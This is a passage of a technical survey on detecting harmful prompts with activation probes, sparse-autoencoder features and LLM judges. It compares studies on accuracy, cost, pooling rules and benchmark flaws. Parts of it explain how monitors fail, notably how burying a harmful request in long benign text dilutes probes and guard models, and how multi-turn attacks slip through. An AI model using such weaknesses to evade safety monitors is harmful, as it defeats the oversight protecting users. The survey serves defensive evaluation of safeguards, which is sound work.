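The next table compares the log-space AUROC of these monitors with that of separately trained classifiers. It also lists the computation each one uses, as a percentage of the guarded model's computation. Anthropic keeps the real architecture secret, so the percentages for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative.

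| Monitor | Illustrative cost | How well it did |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than a classifier costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About level with a classifier costing 25% |

The moving-average probe seems to offer the best tradeoff between performance and compute. It did about as well as the suffix probe with a thirtieth of the compute. It differs from the mean probe only in how it combines the tokens after training, so the mean probe probably did poorly more because of averaging than because the activations lack the necessary information.

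Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers of the model instead of one brought no clear improvement. On prompts like those in training, the partly retrained models had much higher errors than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test. Cunningham and colleagues think that starting from a larger model helps with unfamiliar prompts in a way that doesn't show up in the training data. If they are right, a developer who picks a monitor by its error on synthetic training data could pick the wrong one.

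The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the small classifiers, because the researchers trained each underlying language model on an amount of text proportional to its size. A company that planned to run a small classifier on all its traffic could train the underlying model on much more text.

The study's main caveat is that nobody had attacked these monitors directly. The red-teamers whose prompts appear in the test were attacking other classifiers on other Claude models and got no feedback from the probes. Cunningham and colleagues point out that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they depend on the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

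*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later test of a probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and checks both the prompt and the reply. The test used about 7,000 conversations from red-teaming, and the researchers set each monitor to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It stopped more than a very small classifier did and almost as many as one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it also flagged more harmless science questions. These attacks were also recorded, so the test doesn't show how well a probe alone would withstand direct attacks.

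### Asking the model a question first

Tillman and Mossing studied suffix probes under the name "prompted probing", on passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence. They mainly wanted to know how many labelled examples each method needs. The suffix helped most when examples were scarce. With plenty of examples, ordinary last-token probes partly caught up, and both could beat asking GPT-4o for a yes or no.

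The suffix also reduces the computation needed to check for several kinds of harm. Because the question comes after the passage, the model can process the passage once and reuse that computation for each question. Putting the question before the passage as well improved results only slightly, and the model would have to process the passage again for every category.

Unlike Cunningham and colleagues, Tillman and Mossing did not train dedicated classifiers for comparison. They report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, trained on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best probes. A company that already has a lot of labelled data may therefore gain little accuracy from a probe, although a probe would still save it money.

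### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether probes could learn a broad concept from synthetic data and then recognize it in real text. The concept was a "high-stakes" conversation, where a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in four languages and a range of tones.

A high-stakes input can be harmless. In one training example, a writer in a coastal town where a chemical plant is illegally dumping waste asks how to gather evidence before the damage becomes irreversible. No company would want to block that request. A patient's question about a dangerous drug interaction would also count as high-stakes. Some of the test data contained harmful requests, but the labels still recorded how much was at stake, not whether the user meant harm.

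The tests covered six datasets, including medical notes, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The main probe was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Its average AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.929 for Llama-3.3-70B when prompted to judge the same texts. The probe did about as well as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Probes on two smaller models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.913 and 0.887.

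At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should make decisions that directly affect users. They see probes as the first stage of a cascade.

The labeling process makes the task look easier than it would be in practice. GPT-4o rated each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated between 4 and 7, along with any GPT-4o was unsure about. When the researchers rated some of the remaining conversations themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time but with one another only 78% of the time. A probe that classifies the remaining conversations correctly may do little better than chance on the discarded ones.

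Adding 32 examples from the target dataset improved the probe, and with more it overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the language models the same extra training, so this doesn't show that probes adapt better. Still, the result suggests that an operator should label a small sample of its own traffic before relying on a probe trained only on synthetic text.

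A single word could also mislead the probe. It flagged a harmless question about leaving through an "emergency exit", but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Probes trained specifically on harmful requests can make the same kind of mistake. Those in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

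### One design, three benchmarks

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports what look like much better results for probes on Llama-3.1-8B, at least on one benchmark. The probe is a small neural network with six layers and 12.6 million parameters that reads the model's final layer at the last token. Unlike a linear probe, it can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't. It ran in under a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its reply.

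The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall, on the assumption that half of the test items were harmful.

| Benchmark | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, undisguised prompts only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 0.3% |
| BeaverTails | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% | 15% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% | 13% |

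The model and the probe design are the same in every row, so the gap of about 16 points must come mostly from the data. Dataset size doesn't explain the gap, because BeaverTails, the largest of the three datasets, gave the lowest score.

Khatri and colleagues used only the plain requests in WildJailbreak, not its jailbreaks, so the 99% doesn't measure jailbreak detection, despite the benchmark's name. According to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the dataset, GPT-4 wrote the harmful prompts on instruction, and the harmless ones deliberately resemble unsafe requests. That resemblance makes the test harder than separating harmful requests from obviously harmless ones. But the training and test prompts come from the same process, so a probe may partly learn how GPT-4 writes when asked for harmful prompts.

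Such traces can be very simple. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a popular test set, all end with a full stop, while the harmless instructions in the Alpaca dataset usually don't. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark could separate the two almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training. Nobody has shown that WildJailbreak has a similar flaw, but a score of 99% is a good reason to check.

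BeaverTails' annotators labelled questions and answers together, so a dangerous question with a safe answer can count as safe. The dataset has 99,734 distinct pairs but only 16,851 distinct questions, or about six answers per question. A monitor that reads only the question must give the same verdict for every pair that shares it, even where the labels differ. *CourtGuard* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a major reason why labels change when someone checks them against a policy for prompts.

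People also disagree about what is safe. The annotators for *BeaverTails* (2023) agreed on the safety label about 82% of the time. Agreement and F1 measure different things, so this figure doesn't show that the probe's F1 of 83% is as high as the labels allow. Khatri and colleagues quote higher scores on BeaverTails for larger models, 86.1% for GPT-4 and 89.9% for BeaverDam, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, so noisy labels can explain only part of the gap.

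*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) takes potentially harmful prompts from existing collections, including real jailbreaks and red-teaming conversations. At least three people labelled each item, and they agreed about 74% of the time. They too judged each conversation as a whole, and the prompt received the same label. The lower score on AEGIS is probably closer to what a monitor would achieve on varied, messy requests, although it also includes errors that no monitor could avoid.

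On AEGIS 2.0, the probe scored 83.5%, ahead of two well-known guard models, WildGuard (81.9%) and Llama Guard 3 (77.3%). But the probe was trained on AEGIS examples, while the guard models were trained on other data with other definitions of harm. Ghosh and colleagues got weak results from every outside model they tried on their test set. The claim that the probe competes with models 1,000 times its size also needs some care, because the probe needs the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model to work.

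Khatri and colleagues conclude that safety information in the model is linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of its activations is enough to find it. Their experiment can't show this because they tested a nonlinear network rather than a linear probe. They also tested only one guarded model and left attacks on the probe to future work.

They also did not train a text-only classifier on the same examples, which would show whether the activations add anything. Mishra and colleagues made that comparison on harmful and harmless requests reworded with persuasive framing and jailbreak-style wrappers. Linear probes and small neural networks that read the activations at the end of the user's request both did about as well as classifiers that used sentence embeddings. These embeddings are vectors that a small separate model computes from the text, so a developer can use them without access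 to the activations.

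## Finding a harmful passage in a long input

People paste whole codebases and books into language models, and a harmful request can be one sentence among all that text. A probe may score that sentence correctly, but the prompt can still get through if the pooling rule gives the sentence too little weight.

### Dilution and false spikes

Suppose a probe scores every token and flags any prompt whose pooled score is above 0. A user puts a 10-token request for ransomware inside 9,990 tokens of ordinary code. The probe gives each harmful token +5 and every other token −1, so the mean is

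(10 × 5 − 9,990 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.994

and the prompt passes. With these scores, the mean is above 0 only if the whole prompt is shorter than 60 tokens. An attacker can therefore get past the probe just by adding text.

The maximum is +5 however much code surrounds the request, but this rule is more likely to flag a harmless input the longer the input is. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a high score by mistake. The formula for repeated checks, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, applies here too, with one check per token. The chance of at least one such mistake is 0.1% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 63% for one of a million. To reduce the second figure to 0.1%, the developer would need a probe that makes this mistake on only one token in a billion.

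### Rules between the mean and the maximum

An attention probe learns which tokens should count more. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, a small neural network first turns each activation vector into a shorter vector y_t. The probe then computes two numbers from y_t, using learned lists of weights v and q. The first, v · y_t, is the token's score, and the second, q · y_t, sets its share of the average:

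S = Σ a_t (v · y_t), where a_t = exp(q · y_t) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j)

The shares a_t add up to 1. Some attention probes, including this one, add up the results of several "heads", each with its own v and q.

Attention reduces dilution but doesn't remove it. Suppose q · y_t is 7 higher for the harmful tokens than for the rest. Each harmful token then gets about 1,100 times the weight of a harmless one. In the 10,000-token prompt, the ten harmful tokens get 52% of the total weight, and the pooled score is +2.1. In a million-token prompt, the same ten tokens get only 1.1%, and the score drops to −0.93.

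Long inputs don't make attention probes expensive to run, because the software can update the average as each token arrives:

A_(n+1) = A_n + β (v · y_(n+1) − A_n)

Here A_n is the average after n tokens, and β is the new token's share of all the weight so far. The software has to store only two numbers per head.

MultiMax, a design from the same study, drops the shares and takes each head's highest score:

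S = Σ_h max_t (v_h · y_t)

MultiMax fixes dilution because extra harmless text can no longer lower the score, but every extra token and head adds a chance of a false spike.

The third design, the maximum of rolling means, takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

R_t = Σ a_j (v · y_j) / Σ a_j, with both sums over the ten tokens ending at t

S = max_t R_t

The rule deals with dilution because it averages a harmful token's score with those of at most nine neighbors, however long the prompt is. It only partly deals with false spikes. If all ten tokens count equally, a lone +5 among nine scores of −1 gives an average of −0.4, while ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring +5, give +5. But the learned weights can be unequal, and if an accidental spike gets 1,100 times the weight of its neighbors, the average is close to +5 as well.

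None of these rules is best for every task. McKenzie and colleagues introduced the maximum of rolling means, without the learned weights, for detecting high-stakes conversations, but found that mean and attention probes did better, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. In EleutherAI's blog post *attention probes*, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes, but on one of the two collections of tasks they were not clearly better than probes that read only the last token.

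Attention probes also have to learn which tokens to weight. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that they did worse than mean probes at detecting harmful replies, especially long ones. Harmful examples were rare in the training data, so the attention probes had little evidence about which tokens mattered. Giving the harmful and harmless classes equal importance in training helped a lot, but they still did worse than mean probes.

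### Google DeepMind's test on very long prompts

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of these rules. Their probes read one layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The team trained them on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, and deliberately tested them on different kinds of data.

The long test prompts consisted of short requests surrounded by code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. The researchers removed attacks that overlapped with the training data, which left at most 436. They used no long prompts to train the main probes or set their thresholds.

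The ordinary short prompts also changed, from ones unrelated to coding when setting thresholds to ones entirely about coding in the test. Other test sets contained jailbreaks, conversations that slowly turn malicious, and harmless conversations that seem to be heading that way.

The overall measure is a weighted error:

E = Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i

Here e_i is the error rate on test set i, and w_i is its weight. False alarms on ordinary prompts count most.

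| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Moving-average probe | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
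| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judge | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro judge | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 2.21% |

The mean and attention probes missed nearly all the long attacks and almost never raised a false alarm on long prompts, which is what dilution would produce. MultiMax found almost every long attack but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. If false spikes were independent and equally likely at every token, that would be about one per 11 million tokens, which is still too often for prompts this long. A version with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

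The selected probe, which uses the maximum of rolling means with attention, avoided the worst of both faults. It did less well on conversations that turn malicious over several turns, where it missed about a quarter of the attacks. The training data included only 41 such attacks. A ten-token window also can't combine evidence from separate turns, so the probe depends on the model having already done so in the later tokens' activations.

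### Did the probes beat the judges?

The paper says that a rolling attention probe outperforms all the language models, and its opening figure also shows probes ahead. In its main table, however, the Flash and Pro judges have weighted errors of 2.04% and 2.21%, lower than those of every probe, including the selected probe at 2.64%.

The published totals also don't match the stated weight of 5 for each set of attacks, but they do match a weight of 2. The selected probe doesn't get the best score with either weight. With a weight of 5, Flash would score about 3.1%, while Pro and the probe would nearly tie at about 4.2%.

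The selected probe does win under an earlier weighting that counted missed attacks less, which Kramár and colleagues report in an appendix. With thresholds chosen for that weighting, the probe scores 0.88%, Pro 0.94% and Flash 1.32%. The claim in the text may come from this result. But with those thresholds the probe missed 10% of long attacks instead of 3%, so the result should not do much to reassure an operator who worries about missed attacks.

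The error bars are too wide for any of these rankings to be certain. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version that did best on the validation data. Another 100 runs could easily have produced a somewhat better or worse probe. The advantage over simpler probes is much more certain, since the selected design beat the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of simulated repeats of this procedure. The selected probe also costs over 10,000 times less than the judges, so coming close to their performance is a good result.

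The judges and the probe make different mistakes. On harmless conversations that resemble a gradual attack, the false positive rate was 19.7% for Flash, 13.1% for Pro and 11.5% for the selected probe. Flash missed the fewest real multi-turn attacks. On the short hard negatives, the probe's false positive rate equaled Pro's and was less than half of Flash's. Some of these gaps are based on very few examples. The published false positive rates for the harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the set probably had just 61 conversations, and Flash flagged about five more of them than the probe did.

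The weighted error also barely reflects performance on long attacks. At the weights that reproduce the published totals, missing every long attack adds less than two percentage points to the error. This is why plain attention, which missed 88% of them, still scored slightly better overall than the Flash-Lite judge. A company worried about attacks hidden in long documents should look at the long-attack results separately.

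### Training on long prompts, or searching for a better rule

The most direct way to prepare a probe for long inputs is to train it on them. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, so its design can handle them, but the training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

Most of that cost comes from moving data. If each activation vector had 4,000 two-byte entries, one layer would produce 8 gigabytes of activations for a million-token prompt. The full training set did not fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the researchers built software that swapped parts of it in and out.

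A company might accept this cost once, since probes are so cheap to run. The cost matters more if the company retrains the probe often or tries thousands of designs. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 variations of an attention probe using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model rewrites a program, a test scores the result, and the best versions become examples for the next round.

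Early in the search, AlphaEvolve found MultiMax by itself, with a learned weight for each head. The final design takes each head's highest and lowest values across the prompt, and learns when to reduce a token's score. After retraining on the main training data, it missed 4.8% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.7% of long harmless prompts. Its weighted error was 2.53%, too close to the selected probe's 2.64% to call it better.

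This is weaker evidence than the selected probe's result, because the search scored candidates partly on long prompts, so the long test was not entirely new to the design. Kramár and colleagues think this made little difference, since the design also did well on other data with another model. They also suspect that some of the early progress came from lucky random starts, which a search over thousands of programs is likely to find.

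On datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, the plain attention probe did as well as any other design. The new pooling rules seem to help mainly when real prompts are much longer than the training prompts.

### Technical terms that set off a probe

The topic of a harmless conversation can cause false spikes. A conversation about virology, for example, can contain dozens of words that also appear in requests for help with weapons, and each may get a high score. To limit this, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages scores over a sliding window of tokens, so a flag requires high scores across neighboring tokens.

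*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* argues that this isn't enough, because training still rewards the probe for finding one very suspicious window. It replaces that training rule with an average over the K highest-scoring windows:

S = (1/K) Σ M_t, summed over the K windows with the highest means

Here M_t is the mean score of the 16 tokens ending at t, and K is 8. The rule is meant to make the probe rely on evidence from several places. Overlap between neighboring windows weakens this requirement, since one extreme token raises the mean of 16 windows at once. A second change penalizes uneven scores among the suspicious windows of harmless examples.

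The benefit depends a lot on the harmless examples in the test. With red-team attacks and ordinary ChatGPT conversations, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with both changes had a log-space AUROC of 96.0%, against 93.4% for the rolling attention design from the Gemini study. On conversations that were all about biology, the new probe scored 68.3% and the rolling attention design scored 19.6%. The strongest older design on that set, a probe that weights tokens by their own scores, reached 53.5%. On Google's Gemma 2, that older design came within a point of the new one, so the size of the gain also depends on the model.

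Long professional conversations remain a problem. If experts discuss pathogens for an hour, the probe gives high scores to tokens throughout the text, and no way of combining those scores will make the conversation look harmless. Fixing this would require either better token scores from the probe or a second monitor that can assess the purpose of the whole conversation.

### Text classifiers lose passages too

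The Flash-Lite judge missed more than half of the long attacks, so reading the words directly doesn't prevent dilution. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured the same weakness in 15 guard model configurations. They placed short harmful or harmless texts inside Wikipedia passages that some of the same guards had rated safe, and increased the total length from 256 to about 32,800 words.

On average, the guards caught 76% of the harmful texts at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in strict mode fell from 88% to 33%. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard fell the least, from 84% to 69%.

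To test whether length alone caused this, Chen and colleagues also filled the space with copies of the harmful text. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution. Much like an attention probe, a language model divides its attention into shares that add up to 1. In six guards the researchers examined, the share going to the harmful text at the moment of decision fell by a factor of three to five as the amount of harmless text grew.

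One method is to split the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, check each one separately, and flag the input if any chunk is harmful. Chen and colleagues chose the chunk size according to the input's length and split the input only when the guard had first classified the whole text as safe. Across six guards, detection rose from 74% to 100% on jailbreaks that put many harmful examples before the request, and from 65% to 81% on requests buried in harmless text. Guards that already performed well on long inputs gained little, and checking the chunks takes extra computation.

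Flagging an input when any chunk looks harmful is another form of maximum pooling, so false alarms can build up again. A text of 32,768 words contains 128 chunks of 256 words. If each harmless chunk had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the whole text would have a 12% chance. In the Wikipedia test, the average F1 still rose from 65% to 82%, but harmful texts were far more common there than in real traffic. Chunking also doesn't help against attacks that split a request into harmless-looking parts scattered across a document.

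## Classifiers built on sparse features

So far, using sparse features has usually made monitors somewhat less accurate, and the exceptions depend heavily on the task and on how the researchers pooled the tokens. Researchers had hoped that features would make monitors more accurate, especially on unfamiliar prompts, as well as easier to inspect.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A developer trains an SAE on a language model's activations, using ordinary text and no labels. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built three SAEs for the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their encoder computes a value for every feature i from the activation vector x:

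f_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is a learned list of weights and b_i is a learned constant. If the sum is negative, the value is 0 and the feature doesn't fire. The decoder then rebuilds x from the features that did fire:

x̂ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Each feature adds its own learned direction d_i, scaled by its value, and c is a constant vector. Training minimizes the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

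The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every feature that fires, scaled by λ. The penalty includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise reduce it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions.

The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

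Other SAEs limit the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to 0. A JumpReLU SAE sets a value to 0 unless it exceeds a threshold.

The choice between TopK and JumpReLU SAEs affects how much computation a monitor needs. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes TopK SAEs for Alibaba's open models, including one with about 64,000 features for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. The model's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, so running the full encoder takes about half a billion operations per token, or 3% of the model's own computation. With a JumpReLU SAE, the software can skip every feature the monitor doesn't use. Computing ten features then takes only about ten times as many operations as a linear probe on one layer, which is still very little. A TopK SAE has to compute all the features to find the largest. Tillman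 and Mossing avoided that computation by replacing TopK with JumpReLU after training.

### How features get names

A feature starts out as an unlabeled number in a list. To label it, researchers collect passages on which it activates strongly and ask a language model what those passages have in common.

After describing a feature, researchers can test the description. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a language model the description and some new passages, and asked it to estimate how strongly the feature fired on each. They scored the feature by the correlation between the estimates and the actual values. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well passages matched a feature's description, on a scale from 0 to 3.

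A feature's automatic description can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that picked out Italian examples with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". The mistake would mislead a person reading the monitor's output but wouldn't change the monitor's accuracy, because the classifier uses only the feature's value.

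### From features to a verdict

Most feature monitors first pool each feature over the prompt, usually by taking its highest value on any token:

m_i = max_t f_i(x_t)

The simplest classifier uses one feature and flags the prompt if m_i is above a threshold. The developer picks the feature that best separates the harmful training examples from the harmless ones.

A second kind is a sparse logistic regression. The developer ranks the features by the gap between their averages on the two classes,

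D_i = | average m_i on harmful examples − average m_i on harmless examples |

keeps the top k, and fits a logistic regression to them, with one weight w_i for each.

The developer can also fit all the features at once with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of Σ |w_i| to the error. This penalty drives most of the weights to exactly 0. Smith and colleagues tried both methods and got similar results.

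A developer can also write a rule without weights, such as flagging any prompt in which one of five chosen features fires. A stricter rule could require two features to fire together, for example one for dangerous pathogens and one for airborne spread.

### Anthropic's bioweapons study

Anthropic published the first direct test on harmful prompts in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained logistic regressions to detect prompts related to bioweapons, using either the features or the raw activations of a model's middle layer. They describe the results as preliminary.

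The training prompts were synthetic. The tests used several other synthetic sets and one human-written set. The researchers ran the comparison on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3 Sonnet, using SAEs trained on extra biology text.

With maximum pooling, features matched or slightly beat raw activations on the synthetic sets. On the human-written prompts, raw activations did slightly better, and reading only the last token worked better than maximum pooling. Bricken and colleagues suspect overfitting, because maximum pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt and so more chances to learn quirks of the synthetic data. They found one such quirk, a feature for academic formatting that counted as a sign of harmlessness.

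Features did best on a set of synthetic prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on this set, meaning that it scored the harmless prompt above the harmful one in 4% of pairs. The raw classifier had an AUROC of 0.90 and misordered 10% of pairs. In one case, the raw classifier classified a harmless question about pneumonia differently when it was written in text-message spelling, while the feature classifier still classified it correctly.

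The SAE's training also affected the results. Features worked better when the classifier's data marked human and assistant turns the same way as the training data for the model and the SAE. The extra biology text also helped on every set except the human-written one. A company using the same method with someone else's general-purpose SAE could therefore get worse results.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

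In 2025, Smith and colleagues tried to detect a broader concept, harmful intent, in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks that the classifier had not seen in training. They expected features to do well because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

The 4,046 training prompts came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and from the harmless instructions in Alpaca. The researchers added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts. They also made harmless prompts that contained harmful text, for example by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The final test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

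A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the final test. No single feature could fit the training data. Classifiers using up to about 20 features were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the final test, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

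This result, along with similar ones from other groups, led the team to give basic SAE research a lower priority. It is strong evidence against using these features for this task, but it has two limits. First, the linear probe scored 0.999, so features could at best tie it. Second, the researchers had used features to find and remove formatting differences between their datasets. They learned from one feature, for instance, that only the harmless set contained questions. Without that cleanup, the linear probe might have learned these differences and done worse on the final test.

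### A hundred tasks and a stronger baseline

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether feature probes would help someone who already had five standard methods for classifying raw activations. They collected 113 tasks, most of them unrelated to harm, such as recognizing front-page headlines. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data.

Feature probes had the best validation score on 14 tasks, but adding them to the set of available methods slightly lowered the average test score. Features also gave no meaningful improvement on average when the researchers made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples or by making one class rare. In a direct comparison with logistic regression on raw activations, feature probes did no better when up to half of the labels were wrong, and they often did worse on eight tasks with altered test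 prompts.

These probes used only the last token, so the researchers also tried pooling on 60 of the tasks. Their results depended a lot on the baseline:

| Feature probe | Raw-activation baseline | Share of tasks features won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum pooling | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum pooling | Last token or attention pooling | 8.7% |

Pooling the features gives a large improvement over raw activations only when the raw activations lack a good pooling rule. Kantamneni and colleagues think this may explain the more favorable result from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who pooled raw activations by taking the maximum of each entry over the prompt. That rule works poorly because a single entry of an activation vector usually has no meaning of its own.

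The same problem affects another positive result. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report that features beat raw activations and word counts on safety-related tasks, with F1 scores above 0.8. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the comparison included only baselines that read a single token.

One of the 113 tasks, recognizing grammatical sentences, did favor a single feature. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. Kantamneni and colleagues treated the vote as correct and trained several classifiers on the original labels. The classifiers had about the same accuracy overall, but on the mislabeled sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text did better than a probe with 128 features, which did considerably better than logistic regression on raw activations. A classifier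 with thousands of weights can learn annotators' habits that a classifier with one input can hardly learn. This could matter for harm monitors, since their labels are often disputed.

### OpenAI's test on GPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing got better results for features than Kantamneni or Smith did. They trained an SAE with 512,000 features on GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat. The Qwen SAEs were trained on 0.5 billion tokens, according to Alibaba Cloud.

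With enough labeled examples, a classifier on 1,000 max-pooled features beat a last-token probe at detecting harassment and violence. It roughly matched a suffix probe, without needing an added question. Combining the two methods helped little. With few examples, the suffix probe did better. For harassment, 10 features were nearly enough with plenty of training data.

Tillman and Mossing tested four changes between training and test data, such as training on English and testing on other languages. In two of them, the feature classifier did worse on the new data than a last-token probe that had matched it on the old data.

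The main baselines did not include an attention probe. Adding one removed more than half of the features' wins in the earlier study, so it might have reduced their advantage here too. The test set was also fairly small, with only 149 harassing passages.

### A benchmark where features lost on every model

Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, compared eight detection methods on six datasets and four models in 2026. The benchmark, SAEGuardBench, gave these AUROCs:

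| Model | Raw activations | SAE features | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | 0.237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | 0.391 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.051 |

Rahman reports that the gap remained with other layers, larger SAEs and nonlinear classifiers.

The classifier using Llama-3.1-8B features performed below chance, ranking harmful prompts below harmless ones slightly more often than not. Reversing its rankings would raise the AUROC only to 0.523, so most likely almost nothing it learned carried over to the test prompts. It could also have learned a cue that was associated with harm in training but with harmlessness in the test. For example, if role-play prompts were mostly harmful in training and mostly harmless in the test, a classifier that relied on role-play would tend to rank harmless test prompts above harmful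 ones.

Features from the same model did much better in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and kept each tested dataset entirely out of training. Features had an AUROC of 0.838 and raw activations 0.912. The 0.477 therefore seems to reflect Rahman's particular SAE, layer or data more than a general limit of features in this model. Raw activations did better in both studies, but it would be a mistake to quote 0.391 as the typical loss in performance from using features.

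### A rule with no trained classifier

The Qwen team tried the simplest design on toxic text, such as insults. For each feature, they measured how much more often it fired on toxic examples than on clean ones:

Δ_i = P(feature i fires | toxic) − P(feature i fires | clean)

They kept the features with the largest differences, at most ten from a layer, and flagged a text if any of them fired on any token. On English text, this rule had an F1 above 0.90 with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Adding features beyond the first few hardly helped. Averaged over 13 languages, the rule kept about 99% of its performance when they chose the features using only 400 of the 4,000 examples per language.

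Half of the 1,000 test texts in each language were toxic, so a rule that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67. A rule with 90% precision and 90% recall would flag one clean text in ten, far too many for a monitor that blocks users. False alarms would also become more likely as inputs got longer, as with any form of maximum pooling.

*Qwen-Scope* presents the small number of examples as a reason to use features instead of training a classifier. But raw activations can also work with little data, as Llorente-Saguer showed with 100 examples of each kind. The *Qwen-Scope* result still shows that a few features can capture toxicity quite well. Toxicity is probably an easy case, because offensive words often reveal it, while a request for help with a weapon can be polite.

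### What the reconstruction leaves out

The accuracy gap may arise because the SAE discards information the classifier needs. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ only along one direction, which accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations. A linear probe can put a large weight on that direction and separate the prompts perfectly. An SAE that ignores that direction loses at most one percentage point of explained variance, so its reconstruction looks almost as good as one that includes it.

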